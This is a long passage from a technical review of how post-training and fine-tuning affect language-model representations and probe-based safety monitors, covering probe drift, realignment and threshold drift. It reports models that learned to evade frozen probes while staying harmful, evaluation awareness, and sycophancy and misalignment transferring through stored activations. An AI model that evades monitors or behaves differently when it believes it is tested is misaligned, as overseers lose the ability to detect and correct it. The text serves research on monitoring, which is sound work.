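Laubrock asked models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. The correct answer is known for every text, and the model reads the whole text before answering. Each answer's score was the log probability of "AI" minus that of "human", averaged over both orders of the two options. The measure of sensitivity is

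d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC),

which in the earlier example of two round clouds is the distance between their centres. Zero is chance, and a negative value means that human texts tend to get higher "AI" scores than AI texts do. The last two columns of the table are averages over the six model families.

| Texts | Probes, median d′ | Base models' answers | Post-trained models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat messages | 1.35 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
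| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The probes separated the two classes well, but the answers hardly did. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did about as well as the probes or better, so the information missing from the answers is not subtle.

Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), with a drop in 14 of 18 comparisons. Overall, the models went from barely above chance to somewhat below it. The effect changed direction in two model families when the question came before the text, but sensitivity still fell by 0.29 on average across three wordings.

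A bias towards answering "human" can't explain the negative values, because it would shift all the scores equally without changing their order. But most models gave nearly the same yes-or-no answer to every text, so the result reflects their graded preferences more than their actual answers.

Laubrock could follow the change stage by stage for OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at SFT and then stayed between −0.46 and −0.44. Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at SFT and stayed near zero. Most of the other comparisons also changed at SFT, although OLMo 3 Instruct declined on the chat messages only at DPO.

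### Stitching two checkpoints together

Laubrock used model stitching to find which layers account for the change. This builds a hybrid whose first few layers come from one checkpoint and whose later layers all come from another. The residual stream passes between them unaltered, which works without an adapter because both checkpoints started from the same pretrained weights. If post-training had changed only the final steps towards an answer, each hybrid's judgments would match those of the checkpoint that supplied its upper layers.

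| Model, on the textbook summaries | Apertus 1.5 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| SFT model | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base layers below, SFT layers above | 0.59 (first 8 layers from base) | −0.01 (first 16) |
| SFT layers below, base layers above | −0.50 (first 8 layers from SFT) | −0.48 (first 6) |

The lower layers determined the outcome in both models. Replacing eight of the Apertus base model's 32 layers with SFT layers was enough to ruin its judgments. Post-training was therefore not superficial in the sense of changing only the last layers.

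The hybrid's −0.50 is also much worse than the SFT model's −0.04, so joining two networks has effects of its own. The hybrids stayed close to the original models on a control judgment about general facts, which post-training had hardly changed. But the authorship judgments were close to chance, where a small disturbance can easily reorder the texts, and the control was far from chance. On the chat messages, the first eight SFT layers didn't reproduce the effect of SFT in either model, but the first 16 reproduced at least a large part of it.

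### Exchanging activations at chosen positions

Laubrock used activation patching to find which part of the prompt carries the change. The prompt presents the text, then asks the question and ends with "Answer:" in German. Information in a transformer flows only forwards, so the text can affect the answer only through the tokens that come after it. Laubrock ran one checkpoint on the prompt and stored its residual stream after a chosen layer. He then ran the other checkpoint on the same prompt, replacing its residual stream at that layer with the stored values at selected tokens. If the second checkpoint then judges like the first, the difference between the two was in the activations at those tokens.

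After layer 16, swapping the text's activations between the Apertus base and SFT models changed almost nothing. The base model still scored 0.43 with the SFT model's activations. Swapping the activations of the tokens after the text transferred the whole difference. The base model fell to −0.42, and the SFT model rose from −0.04 to 0.41. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

In Apertus, the text's activations carried between a fifth and two thirds of the difference at most layers up to the twelfth, while in OLMo 2 they carried none at any depth. The result at layer 16 does not prove that the later tokens computed the change, because by then they had been receiving information from the text for 16 layers, and the patch moved all of it at once.

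Results from transferring probes between base and final checkpoints were consistent with this. At the tokens of the text, the probes lost at most 0.15 in d′ on average at any depth. Many were at the highest measurable value, which can hide small losses, but the chat messages left room for a larger loss, and the largest there was 0.16. At the last token, where the answer forms, probes lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. In four of the six model families, even probes trained afresh at that token did worse on at least one set of texts after post-training. Post-training therefore partly reorganised the information at the last token and, in some models, partly degraded it.

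### Negated statements

Post-training can also improve a model's answers about a distinction the base model already represents. Laubrock gave the models true and false statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in all six base models. The OLMo 2 base model's answers, however, reached a d′ (a measure of how well they separated true from false) of only 0.80, and the Apertus base model's answers were inverted, at −0.88. SFT raised d′ to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54, the highest measurable value, for Apertus. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered perfectly.

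Laubrock also trained probes on plain statements ("The city of Bokaro is in India.") and applied them to the negated ones. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, these probes tended to score false negated statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 and −1.43 respectively. They seem to have detected whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". After SFT, probes trained the same way had a positive d′. A "truth probe" can therefore pass every test on simple sentences while detecting something other than truth.

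Stitching located the repair mainly in layers 9 to 16. In all four models that Laubrock traced, the tokens after the statement carried the repair from about the middle of the network onward. In earlier layers, the statement itself mattered, especially in OLMo 2. Inserting the SFT model's activations for the statement into the OLMo 2 base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair. The base model's upper layers could evidently already use a better representation of negation, which SFT supplied. In the other three models, the statement carried at most 19% to 45% of the repair, depending on the model.

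This is a clear exception to the idea that post-training changes only how a model uses its representations. The probes at the last token couldn't have revealed the change, because they were perfectly accurate both before and after post-training.

### What 2,000 labelled examples change

The training data may explain the opposite results. Laubrock searched the SFT data of OLMo 2 and a sample of the Apertus data and found many requests to judge statements true or false, but none to judge whether a text was AI-written.

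To test the effect of such examples directly, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary conversations. The training data for some versions also included 1,994 authorship judgments about German news articles, with either correct or random labels. The table gives the sensitivity of the answers after fine-tuning, averaged over three training runs.

| Test texts | Correct labels | Random labels | No judgments added |
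|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen news from the same source | 4.28 | 0.13 | −0.30 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Short chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels made the model's answers much better on three kinds of text but worse than chance on the chat messages, where the cues from AI-written news lead to the wrong answer. The model hadn't lost the information, because probes could still separate the chat messages about as well after this training (1.32) as in the base model (1.42).

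Laubrock also fitted a probe for AI-written news in the base model, before fine-tuning, and applied it to the chat messages. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Fine-tuning on correct labels seems to have connected the models' answers to a signal the base model already had, even on texts where that signal was misleading.

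The experiment doesn't explain why the official SFT made authorship judgments worse. The version trained on ordinary conversations alone stayed close to the base model, perhaps because its training used only 2% of the official data.

### What this could mean for monitoring character

Suppose a probe of a model's representations detects when a user's message contains a false claim. Post-training could make the model more likely to agree with the claim without making the probe less accurate. A monitor that relied on the probe would then mispredict the model's response, even though it correctly identified what the model represents. Blank and colleagues found that OLMo-3 gives in to mistaken objections more often after DPO, which could happen without any change in how it represents the facts.

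Character representations may also be less stable than representations of the texts in these experiments. Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis come from the model's own answers, and Laubrock found much less stability where the answer begins than in the text the model was given. A probe on the user's message may therefore survive post-training better than a probe on the reply.

### Stored activations that carry a disposition

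Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, ran a similar exchange on behaviours closer to character. As a model generates text, it stores a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token at each attention layer in the KV cache, which later tokens use to retrieve information. Loos and Eberle fine-tuned three models with LoRA on 12 tasks. They then had the original model generate answers using the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model generate answers using the original's.

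A model that read another model's cache largely took on that model's dispositions. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model never did so by itself, but it did 4.8% of the time when it read the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer so far. The fine-tuned models mostly lost their misalignment when they read the original's cache. Sycophancy about geography also transferred, though more of it depended on the cache for the answer. Habits such as always replying in German transferred well, while skills such as extracting structured records generally didn't.

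Much of the effect came from a few tokens in the system prompt and chat template that were the same in every training example. This fits the finding that many chat-only latents in Gemma 2 activate on template tokens. Loos and Eberle suggest that LoRA fine-tuning may work like steering written into the prompt, which brings out behaviour the original model can already produce. Models trained with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning seemed to rely less on the cache, so this explanation may describe light fine-tuning better than the heavy post-training that makes an assistant.

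### Tracing a circuit before and after fine-tuning

None of these exchanges identifies a full circuit. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) traces one, but for a task unrelated to character. The model reads sentences such as "The apple is in Box F" and must later say what Box F contains. In Llama-7B, 72 attention heads account for most of the model's performance on this task. Some find the position of the right object in the text, others pass that position along, and a last group uses it to retrieve the object.

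The same 72 heads reproduced 97% of the accuracy of a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on conversations. They reproduced 88% and 89% of the accuracy of two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, which were better at the task. The circuits in those two models had about 175 heads and roughly contained the original 72. Copying the outputs of the retrieving heads from an arithmetic model into Llama-7B raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the arithmetic model. So fine-tuning kept the mechanism, strengthened it and added more heads that do the same work.

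This is the best circuit-level evidence for continuity here, but it may not extend to character, which can't be reduced to a single word like the answer in the box task. The fine-tunes Prakash and colleagues studied also preserved or improved the ability, and one that reverses a trait could work differently.

### Late layers that depend on earlier ones

If post-training changes late layers, do they still work on the base model's earlier activations? Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested this with all four combinations of base and post-trained early layers (U) and late layers (L). Y is the logit, or score before conversion to a probability, of the post-trained model's preferred token minus that of the base model's. The measure is

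[Y(U_post, L_post) − Y(U_post, L_base)] − [Y(U_base, L_post) − Y(U_base, L_base)].

The first bracket is the effect of swapping in the new late layers when the early layers are also new, and the second is the effect of the same swap when the early layers are old. In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the two effects averaged 2.44 and 0.76, so about two thirds of the late layers' effect depended on changes to the early layers. In a Llama model fine-tuned on mathematics, the effect on mathematical prompts was large and almost the same with new or old early layers (3.28 and 3.43).

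The way a model learns a behaviour can also affect how its layers produce it. Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical answers in four formats. One model in each pair received the format request in ordinary words, and the other received it as a made-up code. In every run, the late layers depended more on the earlier ones in the model trained on codes. A probe at one depth may therefore work for one model but not for another that behaves the same way.

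A companion study, *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026), found that the next-word prediction settles later in the network in instruction-tuned models than in base models. Replacing the late MLPs in the chat version of Gemma 3 4B with those from the base model lowered its score for sounding like an assistant from 4.73 to 3.93, while replacing the early ones gave a score of 4.75. Accuracy on knowledge and reasoning questions changed much less.

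This does not necessarily conflict with Laubrock's finding about early layers, because the experiments measured different behaviours. An assistant's tone may depend heavily on late layers while a judgment about a text depends on early ones. Zhou tested tone in only one model, chosen because its late layers had the largest effects.

### Evaluation awareness across OLMo-3

Frontier models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which could make safety tests unreliable. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) computed a direction for this recognition at the base, SFT, DPO and final stages of OLMo-3's reasoning models. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a real user or an evaluation.

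The directions from the three post-trained stages had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another, but their cosine with the base model's direction was only 0.72 (44 degrees) for the 7B model and 0.83 (34 degrees) for the 32B model. Persona vectors lack this comparison between base and post-trained directions. The main change again came at SFT, although control directions would be needed to tell whether this direction turned more than others did.

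The direction poorly predicted what the models wrote. At least 93.9% of answers from the six models tested contained no sign of evaluation awareness. The correlation between the probe's score for a prompt and a judge's score for the answer never exceeded 0.19 in magnitude, and for most models it was no stronger than with a random direction. Steering towards the evaluation end still made the models more likely to mention being tested.

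The steering effect also changed after the direction had settled. In the 7B model, the effect grew at each later stage, though the directions were almost identical. In the 32B model, it was strongest in the base version, fell after SFT and partly recovered at the final stage. Evidently, later layers can change how they respond to a direction even when the direction itself has barely changed.

### Six ways of training on preferences

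Most of these comparisons find the largest change at SFT, but they cover only a few recipes for the later stages. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three small instruct models with six algorithms, using LoRA and versions of the same preference data. They fitted a new probe to each trained model to distinguish preferred from rejected answers.

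| Algorithm | What it learns from | Preferred and rejected answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, the classic method for human feedback | A reward for each sampled answer | About as separable as before |
| GRPO | Rewards relative to a group's average | Easier to separate |
| KTO | Single answers labelled good or bad | Easiest to separate |
| DPO | Pairs, relative to the starting model | Harder to separate in Llama and Qwen |
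| SimPO | Pairs, without that baseline | About as separable as before |
| ORPO | Pairs, combined with imitation | Harder to separate in Llama and Qwen |

Crosscoder analysis suggested that the declines had different causes under DPO and ORPO. Most features were still shared with the starting model in every case, but DPO rotated more of them, while ORPO weakened many. ORPO also lowered Llama's score on a chat benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12, so its features may have weakened because training damaged the model as a whole.

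Sinha and colleagues attribute the declines to training directly on differences in probability between paired answers. This doesn't explain why SimPO, which also trains on such pairs, preserved the separation. Their sparse autoencoder results are also weak evidence, because they trained the autoencoders on only 200,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of what Kissane and colleagues used for Mistral.

DPO's rotation of features may not be related to the trait suppression at DPO in OLMo-3, because a probe for preferred answers could depend on accuracy, length or style as much as on kindness or honesty. Sinha and colleagues also didn't patch or remove any components, so they can't tell whether the rotated features affect behaviour. Their comparison does suggest that "preference training" is too broad a category for predicting whether an old probe will still work, since two algorithms applied to the same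 preference pairs can affect a representation differently.

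## Probes left unchanged while the model is fine-tuned

Some developers already use probes to monitor their models, as Google does to detect misuse of Gemini. Developers often train a probe on one version of a model and keep using it after they compress or fine-tune the model. Duan tested how well such frozen probes work after these changes. Compressing a model rarely harmed them, but fine-tuning often did, and Duan could repair the damage without new labels. None of the probes measured a trait of the model's own character, so only parts of the result apply to character representations.

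### Four monitors and twelve updates

Duan trained probes for four tasks on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One probe detects harmful requests and another personal information. A third, trained on artificial examples, separates high-stakes situations from low-stakes ones on the same topics. The fourth, which Duan calls refusal-compliance, separates unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. All the probes take the residual stream at the last token of the prompt as input.

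Five of the twelve updates are forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run. Three are LoRA fine-tunes, one each on general instructions, safety and refusals, and rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more are the same fine-tunes with LoRA's added matrices merged into the original weights. The last is a safety fine-tune with QLoRA, which trains the added matrices on top of a quantized model.

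For each test, Duan computed

ΔAUC = AUC on the updated model − AUC on the original model,

using the same frozen probe and the same held-out prompts. A ΔAUC of −0.05 or lower counts as a large drop. An AUC below 0.70 after the update counts as a failure, wherever the probe started. Two models, four monitors, twelve updates, six layers and five probes per layer would give 2,880 tests. Gemma had no public versions for three of the quantization methods, which left 2,520.

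### Which updates made the probes fail

| Update | Tests | Median ΔAUC | Large drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (five methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Duan suggests that quantization does little damage because its designers try to preserve the model's outputs, which often keeps the activations nearly the same too. Fine-tuning has no such constraint. QLoRA did the most damage, even though the same quantization was fairly harmless by itself. Part of the difference between QLoRA and LoRA could come from the data, because the QLoRA fine-tune used only safety training, while the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of training.

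Merging the matrices made almost no difference, as expected, because it leaves the model's computation essentially unchanged. The 1,680 fine-tuning tests therefore come from only eight fine-tunes, four for each model. Duan gives a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 47% for the share of LoRA tests with large drops, but this treats every test as independent, and the uncertainty about someone else's fine-tune is much greater. When Duan repeated the safety fine-tune with three random seeds, the median ΔAUC varied by up to 0.024, which is large compared with the typical LoRA drop of 0.037.

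The differences between monitors were as large as those between updates.

| Monitor | Median original AUC | Large drops, all updates | Large drops, fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57% | 82–86% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | 36% | 50–54% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | 21% | 31% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | 8% | 8–12% |

The last column is calculated from Duan's totals. Quantization caused only 16 of the 768 large drops, none of them for the high-stakes monitor. The other three rows give ranges because Duan doesn't say how many of the 16 belong to each monitor. The last column is the relevant one for someone about to fine-tune a model, and its rates are worse than the headline rates for every monitor except possibly refusal-compliance.

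The criterion also favours probes that start near the maximum AUC. If scores follow the round-cloud model, the separation between the two classes must shrink by 35% to lower an AUC of 0.993 by 0.05, compared with 19% for an AUC of 0.848. This explains only some of refusal-compliance's advantage, because its median change still corresponds to losing about 8% of the separation, compared with 31% for personal information.

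The evidence is mixed on whether a probe degrades most when fine-tuning changes the behaviour it relates to. The refusal-compliance probe stayed fairly stable under safety training, even though that training directly taught the model to refuse. Duan thinks the personal-information probe degraded partly because some of the fine-tunes changed how the model handles such information. But in a later set of tests, the probe's AUC fell by 0.13 to 0.15 under each of three updates, which included safety training as well as privacy training. That fits better with Duan's other suggestion, that personal information is a narrow feature in directions that any fine-tuning easily disturbs.

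Duan also tried to predict the damage before updating the model, using facts such as the layer, the monitor and the probe's original AUC. For kinds of update left out of the training data, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. The 0.72 probably overstates how well the method handles a truly new kind of update, because LoRA and merged LoRA counted as separate kinds. When Duan left one of them out, almost identical results from the other remained in the training data. Developers would still need to check their probes after an update, but the predictions could help them decide which to check first.

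### How realignment repairs a probe

Refitting the probes recovered nearly all of the lost performance, which suggests that the information had moved rather than disappeared. Duan got stronger evidence from realignment, a repair that uses no labels.

The map from a layer's new activations back to its old ones is a matrix A, which a developer can fit on unlabelled prompts by minimising

Σ_i ‖A h_i^new − h_i^old‖².

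If the frozen probe has direction w and offset b, its score on a mapped activation is

wᵀ(A h^new) + b = (Aᵀw)ᵀh^new + b,

so realignment amounts to replacing the old direction w with Aᵀw. Nothing in the fit depends on what the probe detects, and the same A serves every probe at that layer.

In 216 tests, 105 probes needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.69 could pass by reaching 0.71, but the recoveries were much better than it required. The best realigned probes for personal information reached AUCs of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model, and those for harmfulness reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. Replacing the fitted map with a random rotation made the probes much worse.

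A linear map fitted without the labels succeeded, which shows that the updated models still carried the distinctions in linear form. The original representation may have rotated to a new position, but this result doesn't quite show that. If fine-tuning had erased a feature for harmfulness, the map could partly reconstruct the old signal from other features that occur with harmful requests, such as features for weapons or violence. Duan didn't examine which internal directions moved.

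*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) transferred probes between models using unlabelled neutral text and concluded that better alignment between the models does not mean better transfer. A trait may account for very little of the variation in activations on neutral text, so a map between the models could fit almost perfectly on that text and still get the trait's direction wrong. Realignment can also restore a probe's AUC but leave its false-positive rate off target.

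### From properties of prompts to traits of the model

None of Duan's four monitors uses a persona vector or the Assistant Axis. Refusal-compliance is the closest to character, but its labels record whether a request is unsafe rather than whether the model refuses it. The probe could therefore stay accurate even if the model stopped refusing altogether.

Persona vectors come from the model's answers, while Duan's main tests use only the prompt. In a check on 12 probes, the AUC fell by 0.082 when the probes were applied to the response and by 0.030 when they were applied to the prompt. Laubrock likewise found lower stability where the answer begins. A frozen persona probe would therefore probably do worse than the prompt probes in Duan's tables, although 12 tests are too few to estimate how much worse.

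A more basic problem with realigning character probes is that fine-tuning can change the trait itself, such as how malicious the model is. Mapping a prompt's new activation back to its old one is safe when the probe detects personal information in the prompt, because fine-tuning can't change whether that information is there. In the earlier example, a model's answers project to 1 on an evil vector before fine-tuning and to 4 afterwards. A map fitted to reproduce the old activations on the same prompts could bring the projection back to 1. The repaired monitor would then give reassuring scores because the map had removed the change the monitor was supposed to detect. Using labelled answers from the updated model would avoid this, but the repair would no longer be label-free.

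*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) computed axes from honest, deceptive and sycophantic personas and trained probes on activations projected onto those axes. This helped deception probes transfer between datasets, and an axis shared by several harmful behaviours helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy. The tests used different data but kept the model fixed, so they don't show whether the axes would remain useful after fine-tuning.

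The missing experiment would take fairly little work. Chen and colleagues built persona vectors for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the larger of Duan's two models. A researcher could fine-tune that model, collect its answers before and after, have judges label them for sycophancy, and compare the old vector's AUC with that of a refitted one. Until someone does this, Duan's results show only that a light fine-tune can spoil a probe, so a frozen persona probe needs testing after every fine-tune. The rates of 43% and 8% are specific to these monitors and fine-tunes.

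### Replacing activations with angles

Even the low rate for refusal-compliance may not hold for other fine-tunes. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes on the same collection of unsafe and safe-but-alarming requests, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and 7B on only 256 or 512 examples of refusals. Ordinary frozen probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 in AUC on average, while Duan's median loss for this task was 0.005. Including quantization lowers Duan's figure, but the published results don't show how much of the remaining difference comes from the training data or other details.

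In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, by contrast, Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B nine times with LoRA, and the median change in AUC for a harmfulness probe was only −0.009. They couldn't explain why this change was so much smaller than in either of the other results. We therefore have evidence that LoRA fine-tuning sometimes makes a probe unreliable, but no reliable estimate of how often a typical fine-tune does so.

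Bakker and Louizos wanted probes that survive a change of model. They first choose a few hundred example texts, called anchors. Instead of giving the probe an activation, they give it the angles between that activation and the anchors' activations:

r(x) = [∠(g(x), g(a₁)), …, ∠(g(x), g(a_k))].

Here a₁ to a_k are the anchors, and g joins the activations from several layers into one long vector, so the probe receives k angles whatever the size of the model. If training rotated the whole activation space, the angles between activations would stay the same.

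The table shows how much AUC each kind of frozen probe lost after the refusal fine-tunes. The ranges cover LoRA and QLoRA with both amounts of data.

| Model | Ordinary probe, one layer | Angles, one layer | Angles, six layers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080–0.098 | 0.040–0.074 | 0.033–0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048–0.081 | 0.065–0.130 | 0.001–0.012 |

The six-layer version was clearly the most stable, but this may be mostly because it combines layers, which reduces the effect of damage at any one of them. The method uses angles because they can survive a rotation, but that probably doesn't explain the stability. Angles survive a rotation only if the developer recomputes the anchors' activations with the updated model, and Bakker and Louizos got the results in the table with the old activations. Recomputing them didn't consistently help the six-layer probes, and in the 7B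 model the one-layer angles did worse than an ordinary probe. An ordinary probe trained on the same six layers together would test whether the benefit comes from combining layers, but the comparison doesn't include one.

Experiments with separately trained models show that ordinary frozen probes depend heavily on shared weights. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and dimensions, yet ordinary probes for trivia answers did no better than chance when moved from one to the other. Probes built on angles transferred well. An ordinary probe can still work after fine-tuning because the fine-tuned model starts from the same weights and usually stays close to them.

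The angle method also fails in some cases. A probe meant to predict whether a model would solve a math problem had an AUC of about 0.52 on gpt-oss-20b, but a new probe trained on that model reached 0.79.

### Frozen probes across SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning

Duan's LoRA fine-tunes were much lighter than the training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Fighting the Drift*, an anonymous 2026 submission, tested frozen probes across the SFT, preference and reinforcement-learning stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B, and compared them with probes refitted at each checkpoint. According to Shire and Kim's description of the paper, most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes appeared after SFT. Similarly, Heidari and colleagues found that OLMo-3's direction for evaluation awareness rotated substantially at SFT and hardly moved afterwards.

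The gap between a frozen probe and a refitted one can grow because the refitted probe improves, even if the frozen probe gets no worse. For example, if a frozen probe stays at an AUC of 0.80 while a refitted one rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the gap grows by 0.10. Two studies give good reason to expect refitted probes to improve. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that probes for truth made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on the base version, however many labelled examples they had. In OLMo-2-7B, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that the accuracy of probes for name-and-task pairings rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then levelled off. SFT seems to make some information easier to extract while moving it away from where a frozen probe reads it.

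Realignment was less reliable across these stages than in Duan's tests. It closed much of the gap, but sometimes levelled off below the refitted probe and sometimes did worse than the frozen probe. One plausible reason is that SFT on a base model changes the activations in ways a single linear map can't reverse. Duan's 111 successes out of 111 are therefore better evidence about light fine-tunes than about full post-training.

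Another anonymous submission, *The Base Case*, found that probes trained on one checkpoint of OLMo-3-7B or Apertus-8B still ranked examples well on the others. The two results may be compatible, because *Fighting the Drift* also measured how many positives the probes detected at a 1% false-positive rate, where small losses in ranking matter more. In the round-cloud example, a fall in AUC from 0.98 to 0.96 lowers the share of positives detected from 75% to 53%.

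For persona vectors, the nearest evidence over the same stages is still the steering experiments by Moskvoretskii and colleagues. If character behaves like the properties in these probe experiments, a persona probe fitted after SFT should be more likely to keep working after DPO and RLVR than one fitted on the base model is to keep working after SFT. Nobody has tested this.

### Training a model against its own monitor

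In the experiments so far, fine-tuning damaged probes as a side effect. A developer can also use a probe in training, by penalising activations it marks as harmful or dishonest. This training favours changes to whatever the probe measures, and the result depends heavily on whether the developer also updates the probe.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on three models. Two would comply with harmful requests, an early Mistral and a Llama 3 whose refusals someone had removed. The third, Qwen3-14B, sometimes lied under pressure. At each step, the model wrote answers, the probe scored every token, and training adjusted the model to reduce

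L = (average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z)) + β · KL.

A positive score z means the probe detects the bad property. The first term becomes zero once every score is −1 or lower, and the second limits how much the model's answers to ordinary requests change.

The experiments used three ways of handling the probe:

- A frozen probe stays as it was before training.
- A continuously updated probe gets a few more training steps after each change to the model, starting from its current weights.
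- A retrained probe starts from scratch after each change.

The main experiment compared frozen probes with continuously updated ones. With frozen probes, the first term of the loss fell to zero, but the models stayed harmful, scoring above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had learned to move their activations to the safe side of the probe's boundary while still giving harmful answers. With continuously updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially, and Qwen's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them. General abilities changed little in either case.

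These models became less harmful, but they didn't take on the character of a careful assistant. They almost never refused openly. When a user asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the retrained Llama gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Many other answers were garbled. The probe could penalise harmful activations, but it contained no information about what a good answer looks like. The honesty training worked better in this respect, since Qwen's answers stayed coherent and often challenged the user's false claim.

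After the model was trained against continuously updated probes, a new linear probe could still detect harmfulness (AUC 0.85 to 0.90) and dishonesty (AUC 0.98 to 0.99), with scores close to those before training. But these tests used existing examples of harmful and harmless answers, not answers the trained model had written. They show that the model still represents the difference between the two kinds of text, but not that a probe would detect the model's own tendency to cause harm.

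Chen and colleagues' vaccine-like steering also uses a monitoring vector during training, but adds it instead of penalising it. This creates less training pressure to evade the vector, though the model can still adapt to the added push. A developer who uses a persona vector to shape a model therefore needs a separate test of character, because a good score on that vector may no longer indicate good behaviour.

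## Alarm thresholds left fixed while the model is updated

AUC measures how well a probe ranks examples, but a monitor also needs a threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm. Developers usually choose it so that the monitor flags a small share of harmless inputs, often 1%. An update can push many harmless inputs over the threshold without changing the ranking. Shire and Kim measured this across 16 public model updates. In 11 of their 18 test cases, the share of harmless prompts that the monitor flagged at least doubled or fell by at least half, although no AUC changed by more than 0.0058.

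A developer can easily update the threshold for a monitor of prompts by scoring a stored set of harmless prompts with the updated model and picking a new threshold. Doing the same for a monitor of the model's own character is risky, because a rise in scores may be the change that the monitor is meant to detect.

### Why a small shift causes many false alarms

Suppose that harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If an update adds s to every score, the share becomes

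1 − Φ(2.33 − s).

The table gives this calculation for several shifts. Harmful scores have the same spread and a mean 3 higher, as in the earlier example of two round clouds.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Harmless inputs flagged | Harmful inputs caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
| −0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.98 |
| +1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.98 |

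AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a shift that moves them all equally can't change it.

An upward shift in scores makes the monitor catch more harmful inputs but also raise more false alarms, so it looks like an improvement if only the catches are counted. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful. The original monitor catches 75 of them and raises about 1,000 false alarms. After a shift of one standard deviation, it catches 95 but raises about 9,200 false alarms.

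A wider spread also makes the threshold flag more harmless inputs. If the mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation grows to 1.2, it flags 2.6% of them. If the mean also rises by 0.5, it flags 6.4%.

A stricter threshold is more sensitive to drift in relative terms, because it lies further out in the tail. A shift of half a standard deviation multiplies a 1% false-alarm rate by 3.4 but a 5% rate by 2.5. Shire and Kim found a similar pattern, with the rate doubling or halving in 11 of their 18 cases at a 1% target and in 6 at a 5% target. The looser threshold isn't necessarily safer, though, because going from 5% to 12.6% adds three times as many false alarms as going from 1% to 3.4%.

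### Sixteen updates and a 1% threshold

Shire and Kim trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, using the residual stream averaged over each prompt's tokens. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the updated model. They say a monitor "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and "fails open" if the rate falls by at least half.

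The first phase covered seven updates. Six went from a base model to its developer's chat version, and one went from an older base model to a newer one. Two of the seven were also tested on a second set of prompts, making nine cases, of which eight failed closed. The second phase covered nine updates, eight of which started from a model that had already had some post-training. Of the nine, two failed closed and one failed open. The table shows seven of the 18 cases. The last three rows use a different set of prompts from the first four, so the detection rates aren't comparable between the two groups.

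| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
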